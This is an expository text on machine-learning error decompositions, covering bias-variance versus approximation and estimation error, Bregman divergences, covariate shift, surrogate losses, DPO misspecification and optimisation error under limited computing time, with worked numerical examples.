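Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat introduced the bias-variance decomposition to machine learning in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). It is separate from the decomposition into approximation and estimation error. Bias and variance are averages over many training samples and describe the models that training returns, whereas approximation error does not involve training. Barron (1994) nevertheless called the approximation error "bias" and the estimation error "variance", and Dubois and colleagues treat the two pairs of names as equivalent. Brown and Ali list more than a dozen other publications that conflate them.

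### The decomposition for squared loss

Let D be a training sample of n examples and f_out the predictor trained on D. The average model f̄ predicts, at each input x, the mean of f_out(x) over all possible samples D of size n. Nobody trains this model, but it serves as a reference point.

Fix an input x. Under squared loss the Bayes prediction f*(x) is the mean of y given x. Write the error y − f_out(x) as the sum of y − f*(x) and f*(x) − f_out(x), square it, and average over y. The cross-term vanishes because y − f*(x) has mean zero, which leaves

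E_y[(y − f_out(x))²] = E_y[(y − f*(x))²] + (f*(x) − f_out(x))².

Now write f*(x) − f_out(x) as the sum of f*(x) − f̄(x) and f̄(x) − f_out(x), square it, and average over training samples. The cross-term vanishes again, because f_out(x) has mean f̄(x). Averaging over x as well gives

E_D[R(f_out)] = R(f*) + E_x[(f*(x) − f̄(x))²] + E_x,D[(f_out(x) − f̄(x))²].

The terms on the right are the noise, the bias and the variance. The noise is the Bayes risk. The bias, which some authors call the squared bias, is the squared distance between the average model and the Bayes predictor. The variance is the spread of the trained models around their average.

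Geman and colleagues illustrate the extremes with a hundred points along a curve, with added noise of standard deviation 0.2. A fit that passes through every point has no bias at those inputs, but its variance there equals the noise variance, 0.04. A curve chosen without looking at the data has no variance and, most likely, a large bias. Geman and colleagues expected neural networks to move from high bias to high variance as they gain hidden units, and concluded that hard perceptual tasks need the right biases built into the architecture. Neal (2019) later found in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* that both bias and variance fall as networks get wider.

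### Brown and Ali's theorem

For any fixed function g, the excess risk under squared loss is the mean of (g(x) − f*(x))². The bias is therefore R(f̄) − R(f*), and the variance is whatever remains of the expected excess risk, E_D[R(f_out)] − R(f̄). Brown and Ali subtract and add the risk of the best-in-class predictor in the bias, and the risk of the ERM in the variance:

bias = [R(f_F) − R(f*)] + [R(f̄) − R(f_F)]

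variance = E_D[R(f_out) − R(f_ERM)] + E_D[R(f_ERM) − R(f̄)]

The bias is thus the approximation error plus what they call estimation bias, which compares the average model with the best model in the class. The variance is the expected optimisation error plus what they call estimation variance. Estimation bias and estimation variance add up to the expected statistical error, so statistical error contributes to both bias and variance.

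The straight-line example shows that the names of these terms can mislead. Suppose training on 100 examples always stops with the intercept 0.05 above the ERM's. The approximation error stays at 0.0056 because the class has not changed. The average line moves up by 0.05, which raises the bias by about 0.0025. The variance stays at about 0.0003 because the trained lines vary around their average as much as before. Yet the theorem includes the optimisation error of about 0.0025 in the variance. The sum is still right only because the estimation variance is now about −0.002, so the estimation variance measures a real spread only if training reaches the ERM.

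### Averages that lie outside the class

Estimation bias can also be negative, because the average model need not belong to the class and so can have a lower risk than f_F, the best model in the class. Brown and Ali's example uses regression stumps, which predict one constant below a threshold and another above it. One stump predicts 6.1 below 1.6 and 9 above. The other predicts 7 below 2.1 and 9.8 above. Their average predicts 6.55 below 1.6, 8 between 1.6 and 2.1, and 9.4 above 2.1. It has three levels, so it isn't a stump, and it fits the data in the example better than any stump can.

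A smaller case makes the arithmetic easy. Let y equal x, with x uniform between 0 and 1 and no noise. The best stump splits at 1/2 and has a risk of 1/48, which is the approximation error. Suppose that training finds the ERM, and that depending on the sample this is one of two stumps with equal probability:

- a split at 1/3, with levels 1/6 and 2/3
- a split at 2/3, with levels 1/3 and 5/6

Each has a risk of 1/36. Their average has levels 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 on the three thirds of the interval, and its risk is 1/72. The bias is therefore 1/72, which is lower than the approximation error of 1/48, and the estimation bias is 1/72 − 1/48 = −1/144.

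Getting the lower risk requires averaging the trained stumps and predicting with the average, because the individual stumps are no better than before. The expected statistical error can't be negative, so a negative estimation bias always comes with an estimation variance at least as large in magnitude. Here the estimation variance is 2/144 and the statistical error is 1/144. The hypercompression in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression was a similar effect under log-loss.

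Brown and Ali also tested regression trees, which split the inputs repeatedly, whereas a stump splits them once. The outcome was x + 5 sin(2x) plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3, for x between 0 and 15. At each depth they trained trees on 1,000 independent samples of 100 points. The bias fell to zero beyond depth 6 because a negative estimation bias cancelled the approximation error, which stayed positive. Someone who used bias to judge what the trees can represent would wrongly conclude that the class contained the target. Nearest-neighbour regression gave similar results.

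The size of the approximation error in this experiment is less reliable than its sign. Brown and Ali used the lowest risk among the 1,000 trained trees as the best-in-class risk. Each tree had learned from 100 noisy points, so the lowest risk among them is only an upper bound on the lowest risk in the class. A tree of depth 7 can have 128 leaves, and a staircase with 128 equal steps can follow this curve with a mean squared error of about 0.06, against a noise variance of 9. The true approximation error at that depth is therefore at most about 0.06, and probably far below the plotted value. It is still above zero, since no staircase equals a smooth curve. In a simulation, retraining on fresh samples is enough to estimate the average model, but finding the best model in a class requires a search through the class.

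For squared loss, estimation bias can't be negative in a convex class, such as the straight lines.

### Do the two splits coincide for least squares?

Brown and Ali say that, for ordinary least squares, the bias equals the approximation error and the variance equals the expected statistical error. They argue that least squares is unbiased, meaning that the fitted coefficients, averaged over samples, equal those of the best linear function. The average model would then be f_F, and the estimation bias would be zero. Least squares also finds the ERM exactly, so there is no optimisation error.

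The argument works when the class contains the true regression function. When it doesn't, and the inputs are random, the fit can be biased. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, distinguish the best line for the population from the best line for the sampled inputs. Averaging the fitted line over the noise alone gives the best line for the sampled inputs. If the true curve bends, that line changes from sample to sample, even without noise, and its average need not be the population's best line. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, accordingly describe the least-squares estimates as "asymptotically unbiased".

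The running example shows the failure with two training points. Without noise, y = x², and the line through the points at x₁ and x₂ has slope x₁ + x₂ and intercept −x₁x₂. The inputs are independent with mean 1/2, so the average slope is 1 and the average intercept is −1/4. The average line is therefore x − 1/4, but the best line is x − 1/6.

The gap between the curve and the average line is (x − 1/2)², and its mean square, 1/80, is the bias. The bias exceeds the approximation error of 1/180 by 1/144, which is the square of the 1/12 gap between the average line and the best line. A single fitted line differs from the curve by (x − x₁)(x − x₂), with mean square 1/30. The variance is therefore 1/30 − 1/80 = 1/48.

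The discrepancy soon becomes negligible with more data. For large n, the average line is about 1/(15n) too low, so at 100 examples the estimation bias is about 0.0000004, compared with an approximation error of 0.0056. An analyst fitting this line could safely treat the two splits as the same, although they are exactly equal only in the limit of infinite data.

Authors also differ in what they average over when they define bias and variance. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, compute bias and variance for fixed training inputs, then average the results over the inputs. In the two-point example the inputs determine the line, so by this definition the variance is zero and the whole 1/30 is bias. The table gives the three ways of splitting the same expected excess risk.

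| Split of the expected excess risk, 1/30 | Approximation error or bias | Statistical error or variance |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation and statistical error | 1/180 | 1/36 |
| Bias and variance over whole training samples | 1/80 | 1/48 |
| Bias and variance for fixed training inputs | 1/30 | 0 |

Rosset and Tibshirani use their version to compare predictions at new inputs with predictions at the training inputs. For least squares, with noise that does not depend on the inputs, they prove that the bias and the variance are each at least as large at new inputs as at the training inputs. In the two-point example, the line passes through both training points, so all of the error occurs at new inputs.

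### Which losses allow each split

The split into approximation, statistical and optimisation error holds for any loss. The bias-variance formula needs the cross-terms to vanish, which they do for a family of losses called Bregman divergences. Each comes from a strictly convex, differentiable function φ. For single numbers p and q, the divergence is

B(p, q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(p − q).

This is the height of φ at p above its tangent at q, so it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. With φ(p) = p², it is the squared difference (p − q)². With φ(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities, which equals the log-loss when the outcome p is 0 or 1.

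Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof that at each input

E_D,y[B(y, f_out)] = E_y[B(y, f*)] + B(f*, f̄) + E_D[B(f̄, f_out)].

The Bayes prediction f* is still the mean of y, but the central prediction f̄ is now the value z that minimises E_D[B(z, f_out)], which need not be the mean of the predictions. One finds it by averaging φ′(f_out) over training samples and applying the inverse of φ′. For log-loss, φ′ is the log-odds, so the odds of the central prediction are the geometric mean of the models' odds. If half the trained models give an event a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.5, their odds are 9 and 1. The geometric mean is 3, so the central prediction is 0.75, while the ordinary mean of the probabilities is 0.7.

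Brown and Ali prove their theorem for all Bregman divergences, with f̄ defined in this way. In logistic regression under log-loss, f̄ stays in the class because an average of linear log-odds is linear. The estimation bias therefore can't be negative, as with the straight lines under squared loss.

They left open which other losses have such a decomposition. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, answered the question for continuous, non-negative losses that are zero only when prediction and outcome agree. The noise must depend only on the outcomes, the variance only on the predictions, and the bias only on the two central values. Only Bregman divergences, possibly after an invertible change of variables, have such a decomposition. Heskes concluded that neither absolute error nor 0/1 loss has one.

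Under 0/1 loss, disagreement among trained classifiers can raise or lower the expected error. Suppose 60 per cent of them predict 1 for an input and 40 per cent predict 0, so the central prediction is the majority answer, 1. Compared with every classifier predicting 1, this disagreement raises the expected error from 0 to 0.4 if the correct label is 1, and lowers it from 1 to 0.6 if the correct label is 0. A variance term that does not depend on the label cannot account for both changes. Wolpert (1997), in *On Bias Plus Variance*, proposed correction terms for the squared-loss formula, each a covariance between the learning algorithm and the target. One of them helps to explain a counterintuitive decomposition that Jerome Friedman had found for 0/1 loss.

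Brown and Ali adapt a more general solution from Gareth James, which compares risks directly. The "bias-effect" is the risk of the central model minus the Bayes risk, and the "variance-effect" is the expected risk of a trained model minus the risk of the central model. The two add up to the expected excess risk whenever a central model exists, but the variance-effect can be negative, as it is when the majority is wrong. The bias-effect still equals the approximation error plus an estimation bias.

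With 0/1 loss, the central model is a majority vote, which can easily fall outside the class. In the exclusive-or example, the approximation error of perceptrons is 1/4. Suppose training returns one of three perceptrons with equal probability. The first outputs 1 unless both inputs are 0, the second outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1, and the third outputs 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Each is wrong on one of the four input pairs, and no two are wrong on the same pair. Their majority vote is therefore right on all four, so the bias-effect is zero and the estimation bias is −1/4.

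## 2000 to 2026: test data and losses that differ from those in training

The three errors are all defined for one population and one loss. People use many models on inputs from a different population, and they often care about a loss other than the one minimised in training. Either difference can add an error that more data and better training do not remove.

On the interval from 0 to 1, the best straight line for the curve x² is x − 1/6, with an approximation error of 1/180. Suppose we use this line to predict x² for x uniform between 1 and 2. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, but the right answer is 4. Its mean squared error on the new interval is 241/180, or about 1.34. Straight lines can approximate the curve equally well on both intervals, since the best line on the new one, 3x − 13/6, also has an error of 1/180. The other 240/180 arises because the line was fitted to training data from the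 old interval.

Write S for the source population, which supplies the training data, and T for the target population, on which the model has to perform. Let f_S and f_T be the best members of the class for each. The excess risk on the target is then

R_T(f_out) − R_T(f*) = [R_T(f_out) − R_T(f_S)] + [R_T(f_S) − R_T(f_T)] + [R_T(f_T) − R_T(f*)].

The bracketed terms are the effect of a finite sample and imperfect training, the effect of the shift, and the approximation error on the target. In the example, the effect of the shift is 4/3, even with unlimited data from the old interval.

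Adding x² as a feature removes this source of error, because the true curve is then the best fit in the model class on both intervals. The shift still makes the sample less useful, because small errors in the coefficients cause larger prediction errors farther from the data. With n examples from the old interval, the expected error is about 2.55/n on the new interval, 85 times the 0.03/n on the old one. With 10,000 examples, the expected error on the new interval is only about 0.00026.

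### When reweighting the sample helps

Statisticians call a change in the distribution of inputs covariate shift if the distribution of the outcome given the input stays the same. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed that ordinary maximum likelihood remains optimal in the limit of large samples if the model is correct. The true parameters minimise the expected log-loss at every input, so they remain the best choice whatever the distribution of inputs. Fitting a misspecified model means accepting larger errors at some inputs to reduce errors at others, and the best compromise depends on how often each input occurs.

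For that case Shimodaira's optimal method multiplies each example's loss by the density ratio w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x), which is how much more common the input is in the target population than in the source. This importance weighting works because

E_S[w(x)·loss] = E_T[loss],

so the weighted training loss estimates the target risk without bias. It requires training inputs wherever the target has them, and is therefore no help on the interval from 1 to 2.

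Suppose instead that the target inputs are uniform between 1/2 and 1. The ratio is 2 in the upper half of the old interval and 0 in the lower half, so weighting discards the examples in the lower half. The unweighted line approaches x − 1/6, whose error on the upper half is still 1/180, or 0.0056. The weighted line approaches 3x/2 − 13/24, whose error there is 1/2880, or 0.00035. If the class includes x², both fits approach the true curve, but the weighted fit uses half as many examples, so its statistical error is 0.06/n, compared with 0.03/n without weights.

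If the target inputs occupied only the top hundredth of the interval, weighting would discard 99 per cent of the sample. For moderate samples, Shimodaira therefore recommended a compromise between equal weights and the full density ratio, chosen with an information criterion. A common compromise is to raise the density ratio to a power between 0 and 1.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, strengthened the case for not reweighting the training data. They proved that, for a broad family of correct parametric models, no method beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. They also argued that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately correct.

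However, ERM can do badly on the target when the class is only approximately correct. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) gave an example with a class of two functions in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose that all target inputs lie in a region that holds 1 per cent of the training inputs. One function is off by 0.05 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.0025 in training and on the target. The other is exactly right outside the region and off by slightly less than 0.5 inside it, so its training error is just under 0.0025. With enough data, ERM therefore chooses the second function, whose error on the target is nearly 0.25, nearly a hundred times that of the first.

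Their remedy, disagreement-based regression, compares each pair of functions only on training inputs where the two predictions differ by more than a threshold. It then picks the function that does best in its worst comparison. In the example, the two functions differ substantially only inside the small region, so the method picks the one that is fairly accurate everywhere. With unlimited data, the method's error is within a constant factor of 0.0025 however large the density ratio, and the analyst needs no information about the target inputs. The guarantee requires some member of the class to be close to the truth at every input, so it does not cover straight lines fitted to a curve over a long interval.

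Research in 2026 is still largely about how much to correct for the shift. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) averages over different degrees of weighting, because the best degree depends on the noise, the severity of the shift and the misspecification, all of which are unknown. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) instead computes the weights from a learned summary of each input, which must keep everything relevant to the outcome. Inputs with the same summary share a weight, so the weights vary less, and under certain conditions the excess risk is lower.

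### A bound when the labels may change too

A spam filter trained on one group's email may have to serve a new user who receives different messages and also disagrees about what counts as spam. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave a bound for such cases. The learner has labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and the loss is 0 or 1. For every f in the class F,

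R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + D + λ, where λ = min over g in F of [R_S(g) + R_T(g)].

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of members of F, between how often the two members disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. D does not depend on labels, so an analyst can estimate it from unlabelled samples.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Let g be the member with the smallest joint error, λ. On the target, f's error rate is at most g's error rate plus the rate at which f and g disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most D, and the source rate is at most R_S(f) + R_S(g). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

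The exclusive-or function illustrates what λ measures. Let the source contain the input pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), equally often, and let the target contain (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), also equally often. A perceptron can label either population perfectly, but no perceptron can label all four pairs correctly. The perceptron with the lowest combined error is wrong on one pair that occurs in only one population, so λ = 1/3. D is also 1/3. A perceptron that outputs 1 unless both inputs are 0 has no source error, so the bound limits its target error to 2/3. Its actual target error is 1/3, because it mislabels (1, 1).

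Here λ is an approximation error that arises because a single perceptron has to classify both populations. Labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs are not enough to find λ. Both would have been the same if the correct label for (1, 1) had been 1, but λ would then have been zero. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that, without assumptions about the shift, these two kinds of data do not determine a classifier's target error.

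Adding the product x₁x₂ as a feature reduces λ to zero and the bound to 1/3. The learner still has no evidence about (1, 1), and only D now reflects this. In general, enlarging the class can lower λ, but it cannot lower D and may raise it. Sometimes no class can reduce λ. If two users label identical messages in opposite ways, for example, every filter has a joint error of 1.

Several authors have tried to remove λ. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) replaces it with the disagreement between the two populations' true labelling rules, which is zero under covariate shift. But the distance term must then cover the true rules themselves, which it does only if they lie close to the class, so misspecification still matters.

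Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, keeps λ, which is unavoidable in the worst case, and removes the source error instead. The idea is to look for a predictor that, on target inputs, disagrees with each member of F no more often than that member errs on the source, give or take a small ε. Applying this to the member g with the smallest joint error gives

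R_T(f) ≤ R_S(g) + ε + R_T(g) = λ + ε.

A learner that trains only on the source can guarantee the same bound plus a version of D.

The new bound is tighter than the older one, but both are loose. If all four exclusive-or pairs are equally likely in both populations, there is no shift and the best perceptron has a risk of 1/4. The older bound on that risk is 3/4, and the new one is 1/2, the same as the risk of guessing at random. These results are more useful for identifying what an analyst has to assume than for predicting an error rate. Some labelled target examples would be more informative than any of these results, and Ben-David and colleagues also worked out how to weight a few such examples against a large source sample.

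### Training on a substitute loss

Minimising the number of classification mistakes is computationally intractable for many classes of functions, so training usually minimises a surrogate loss that is smoother or at least convex. If the labels y are −1 and +1 and the prediction is the sign of a score f(x), the margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is correct. The surrogate φ(m) penalises low margins, and its expected value is R_φ.

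Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, treated the surrogate as an additional source of approximation error. They proved that

ψ(R(f) − R(f*)) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*,

where R_φ* is the lowest surrogate risk of any measurable function, which in practice means any function at all. The function ψ depends only on the surrogate. The table gives three cases, with the guarantee each provides when the surrogate risk is within 0.01 of its minimum.

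| Surrogate | φ(m) | ψ(θ) | Excess 0/1 risk is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | θ | 0.01 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | θ² | 0.10 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.14 |

A convex surrogate gives a useful bound exactly when it is differentiable at m = 0 and has a negative slope there. A decreasing loss with a kink at that point can fail. In one of Bartlett and colleagues' examples, the best score for an input that is positive 40 per cent of the time is zero, which favours neither label.

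The guarantee compares f with the best of all functions, but the class used in practice may contain nothing close to that. On exclusive-or, logistic regression sets all its weights to zero, as does a linear score trained with any other strictly convex surrogate. The four margins of a linear score always sum to zero, so their average loss is lowest when all four are zero. The 0/1 risk is then 1/2, twice that of the best perceptron. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem still holds but guarantees nothing here, because the approximation error in the surrogate loss is so large.

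Later work put the hypothesis class into the guarantee. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, compare both risks with the best in the class, H being their letter for what is F here. Their bounds have the form

R(f) − R(f_F) + M ≤ Γ(R_φ(f) − min over g in F of R_φ(g) + M_φ),

where Γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. M and M_φ are "minimisability gaps" for the two losses. Each is the best-in-class risk minus the risk that would be possible if a different member of F could handle each input.

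The gain is clearest when the gaps are zero. Suppose F contains every function with scores between −1/2 and 1/2, and the inputs determine the labels. The hinge loss can't fall below 1/2, so neither can the 2006 bound. But a score with the wrong sign has a hinge loss at least 1/2 above that minimum. The 0/1 risk is therefore at most twice the amount by which f's hinge risk exceeds the lowest in F, and it goes to zero as training reduces that excess to zero.

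Linear scores on exclusive-or show no such gain. Weights chosen separately for each pair could fit it perfectly, so the gaps equal the full approximation errors and the new bound reduces to the old one. H-consistency bounds help when the class limits the size of the scores, but much less when it ties together the answers at different inputs, which is the restriction that makes straight lines and perceptrons misspecified.

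Zhong's *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) collects the earlier results. For common smooth surrogates, the bound on the 0/1 error shrinks only as the square root of the surrogate error, as it does for the quadratic and exponential losses in the table. Zhong also shows that no non-trivial bound exists for convex surrogates when an adversary may perturb the inputs. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) avoids the square-root rate by using smooth losses with a linear core, which combine the hinge loss's better rate with easier optimisation.

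Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *H-consistency bounds for pairwise misranking loss surrogates*, found that linear models and neural networks have no meaningful bounds of this kind for ranking, where the task is to put pairs of items in the right order. *Mind the Gap* (2026) recovers a bound by requiring a minimum difference between the scores of the two items. Its result covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other.

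### Two cases from language models

DPO can lower a model's average reward even with unlimited, noise-free comparisons. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter, θ, and chooses the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0 with an average reward of 2. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, training raises θ because A usually wins, and this makes B, the best response, less likely. With DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model set to 10, θ ends near 0.1 and the average reward falls to 1.97. If the comparisons are between A and B instead, θ ends near −0.05 and the average reward rises to 2.02.

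The straight line had the same problem, but here the inputs are pairs of responses. No value of θ reproduces all three rewards, so the imperfect fit that training reaches depends on the mix of comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues add auxiliary variables to the loss to make the fit more flexible, and their version agreed with held-out human preferences more often than DPO did.

Language models trained on next-token prediction are used with a different loss and different inputs from those in training. Training minimises log-loss one token at a time on human text, while users care about whole passages, which the model writes by continuing from its own earlier tokens. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measure the error by the squared Hellinger distance between the true and learned distributions over whole sequences,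 ∫(√p − √q)². If the model class contains the true distribution, this error goes to zero with more data at a rate that need not depend on the sequence length H. For some classes that don't contain it, the best member has an error of at most ε², but next-token training picks one with an error of order ε²H, capped at a constant. With ε² = 0.0001 and a thousand tokens, the best member's error is at most 0.0001, while the error of the one picked by training is of order 0.1.

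Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that sums a loss over tokens has this problem in the worst case. Another estimator avoids it and stays within a constant factor of the best member, but is impractical to compute. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor for a simplified class of language models with fixed features. When there are only two possible tokens, more computation can reduce the factor somewhat. For any fixed K, a polynomial-time algorithm lowers it from about H to about H/K.

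## 2007 to 2026: optimisation error and limited computing time

Rohatgi and colleagues' more accurate estimator for language models takes too long to compute. Limited computing time also affects ordinary learning, but learning theory seldom took it into account before Bottou and Bousquet did in 2007.

Their argument starts from the fact that the empirical risk is only an estimate of the risk. If the two differ by about 0.01, lowering the empirical risk by another 0.000001 is unlikely to improve predictions, and the time would be better spent on more examples. Bottou and Bousquet therefore let training stop at any function whose empirical risk is within a tolerance ρ of the minimum. The learner's problem is then to choose the class F, the tolerance ρ and the number of examples n so as to minimise

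approximation error + statistical error + optimisation error,

subject to n ≤ n_max and T(F, ρ, n) ≤ T_max,

where T is the training time. The number of examples is a choice because a learner short of time may do better to ignore some of the data.

Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if the number of examples is the limiting constraint, and large-scale if computing time is. In a small-scale problem, the learner has time to make ρ negligible, which leaves only Vapnik and Chervonenkis's trade-off between approximation and statistical error. In a large-scale problem, a looser tolerance can lower the excess risk overall by letting the learner process more examples in the time available. A problem with a million examples is therefore still small-scale if there is time to fit them all properly.

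### Gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent

The gradient of the empirical risk is the direction in which it rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters in the opposite direction, and each step requires a pass over all n examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient on one randomly drawn example at each step, and shrinks the steps over time so that the noise averages out. Both algorithms have second-order versions, which also use the curvature of the empirical risk.

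Bottou and Bousquet compared the four algorithms on models that are linear in d parameters, with a convex, smooth loss. The table omits constant factors.

| Algorithm | Cost of one step | Steps to tolerance ρ | Time to tolerance ρ | Time to excess error ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | nd | κ log(1/ρ) | ndκ log(1/ρ) | (d²κ/ε^(1/α)) log²(1/ε) |
| Second-order gradient descent | d² + nd | log log(1/ρ) | (d² + nd) log log(1/ρ) | (d²/ε^(1/α)) log(1/ε) log log(1/ε) |
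| SGD | d | νκ²/ρ | dνκ²/ρ | dνκ²/ε |
| Second-order SGD | d² | ν/ρ | d²ν/ρ | d²ν/ε |

Here κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the empirical risk at its minimum, and ν measures the noise in single-example gradients. The bound on the statistical error is ((d/n) log(n/d))^α, where the exponent α, between 1/2 and 1, describes how fast the error falls with more data.

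The tolerance ρ and the statistical error should both be about ε, since a tolerance far below the statistical error wastes time and one far above it wastes data. A statistical error of ε requires roughly (d/ε^(1/α)) log(1/ε) examples. Substituting this number for n and ε for ρ in the time for gradient descent gives its entry in the last column. The time for SGD does not contain n, so only ρ changes.

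For each further decimal place of accuracy, gradient descent needs a fixed number of extra steps, whereas SGD needs ten times as many steps in total. SGD is therefore the worse optimiser, but it can still reach a lower excess risk in the same computing time. Suppose d, κ and ν are all 10, and we have a million examples and time to compute a million single-example gradients. Take the slow statistical rate, α = 1/2, and set the omitted constants to 1. After t steps, gradient descent is within e^(−t/κ) of the minimum and SGD is within νκ²/t.

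| Method | Examples used | Steps | Statistical term | Optimisation term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all the data | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.905 | 0.916 |
| Gradient descent on a subset | 20,000 | 50 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.068 |
| SGD | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

Gradient descent has time for only one step on the full data. It does much better on 20,000 examples, which is close to the best subset size, but its total error is still almost six times that of SGD. To get within 10⁻⁸ of the minimum on the full data, gradient descent would need 184 million single-example gradients and SGD would need 100 billion. That accuracy would be of little use when the statistical term is 0.011.

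The advantage of SGD depends on the condition number κ, because its computing time grows with κ². With κ = 200 and the same budget, the sum is about 0.41 for SGD and 0.21 for gradient descent on its best subset.

In a later version of the paper, Bottou and Bousquet tested the idea on 781,265 news documents, training a linear classifier to recognise one category. Training took 23,642 seconds with SVMLight, a standard program for this problem, 66 seconds with another program called SVMPerf, and 1.4 seconds with SGD. Their error rates on 23,149 test documents were 6.02, 6.03 and 6.02 per cent. The standard error of such a rate is about 0.16 percentage points, so this test showed no meaningful difference in accuracy between the three classifiers.

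With the logistic loss, a second-order method called TRON reached the minimum to ten digits in under a minute, an accuracy SGD could not match. But the test loss had stopped falling long before TRON overtook SGD. The experiments also confirmed that discarding data can help. With one second of computing time, another standard optimiser did much better on 30,000 examples than on the full set. However, Bottou and Bousquet had no rule for choosing the subset size in advance, and SGD on the full set reached the same test loss much faster.

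The factor of 17,000 between SVMLight and SGD reflects SVMLight's slowness more than SGD's speed. Bottou's software page, *Stochastic Gradient Descent (v.2)*, lists another method that solves the same problem in 2.5 seconds, compared with less than one second for SGD. On a second data set, that method took 19 seconds, while plain SGD took 51 and made slightly more errors. A version of SGD that averages its parameters over time took 4 seconds and matched the other method's error rate.

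Bottou and Bousquet hold the class fixed and leave the approximation error out of the comparison, because they thought they could not treat it meaningfully without also discussing how to choose features. The last column of their table gives the time until the excess error is at most a constant times the sum of the approximation error and ε. Their results therefore help an analyst choose an algorithm for a given class, but not decide whether to spend the next hour on more steps or on a larger class. For straight lines fitted to x², no algorithm in the table can reduce the excess error below the approximation error of 0.0056.

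### Two definitions of optimisation error

Bottou and Bousquet define optimisation error as the difference in risk, R(f_out) − R(f_ERM). Their tolerance ρ limits the difference in empirical risk, R_emp(f_out) − R_emp(f_ERM), called the empirical gap here. Many theory papers, including Jiao and colleagues' review, use the name "optimisation error" for the empirical gap.

The difference in risk from the exact identity can have either sign, but the empirical gap can't be negative, because the ERM has the lowest empirical risk by definition.

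Optimisation error and the empirical gap can have opposite signs, as a small example shows. Suppose y has mean 0.2 and variance 1, the class consists of all constant predictions, and there are 25 training examples. Under squared loss the ERM is the sample mean, with an expected excess risk of 1/25 = 0.04. A single gradient step of size 1/4, starting from zero, goes half-way to the sample mean. This prediction is 0.1 too low on average, which contributes 0.01 to the excess risk, and its variance is a quarter of the sample mean's, which contributes another 0.01. Stopping there gives an expected optimisation error of 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02, while the expected empirical gap is +0.02. If the true mean were 1, stopping half-way would be harmful, with an expected optimisation error of +0.22.

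Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study the extreme case of models with enough parameters to classify every training example correctly. Scaling up the weights of such a model always lowers its training loss, so no ERM exists and gradient descent increases the weights for ever. The model's predictions, including the wrong ones, become more and more confident. Wu and colleagues prove that, when the logistic model is correct, the excess risk under log-loss goes to zero with early stopping and to infinity without it. To reach a small excess risk under 0/1 loss, early stopping needs a number of examples that is polynomial in the size of the problem, while any method that fits the training labels perfectly needs exponentially many.

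The number of steps can therefore control complexity much as the size of the class does. Lin, Rosasco and Zhou (2015), in *Iterative Regularization for Learning with Convex Loss Functions*, prove bounds on the excess risk when the number of steps grows as a suitable power of the sample size. The right power depends on the target and the noise, so analysts usually stop training when held-out error stops falling.

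The exact definition is awkward for very large networks, because a sample with many perfect fits has many ERMs with different risks. Theorists who study algorithms also prefer the empirical gap because it involves only the training sample. To turn it into a bound on the excess risk, let Δ be the largest difference between risk and empirical risk anywhere in F, and write

R(f_out) − R(f*) = [R(f_out) − R_emp(f_out)] + [R_emp(f_out) − R_emp(f_F)] + [R_emp(f_F) − R(f_F)] + [R(f_F) − R(f*)].

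The brackets that compare a function's risk with its own empirical risk are each at most Δ. The difference between the empirical risks of f_out and f_F is at most the empirical gap, because f_F cannot have a lower empirical risk than the ERM. The last bracket is the approximation error. Therefore

R(f_out) − R(f*) ≤ approximation error + empirical gap + 2Δ.

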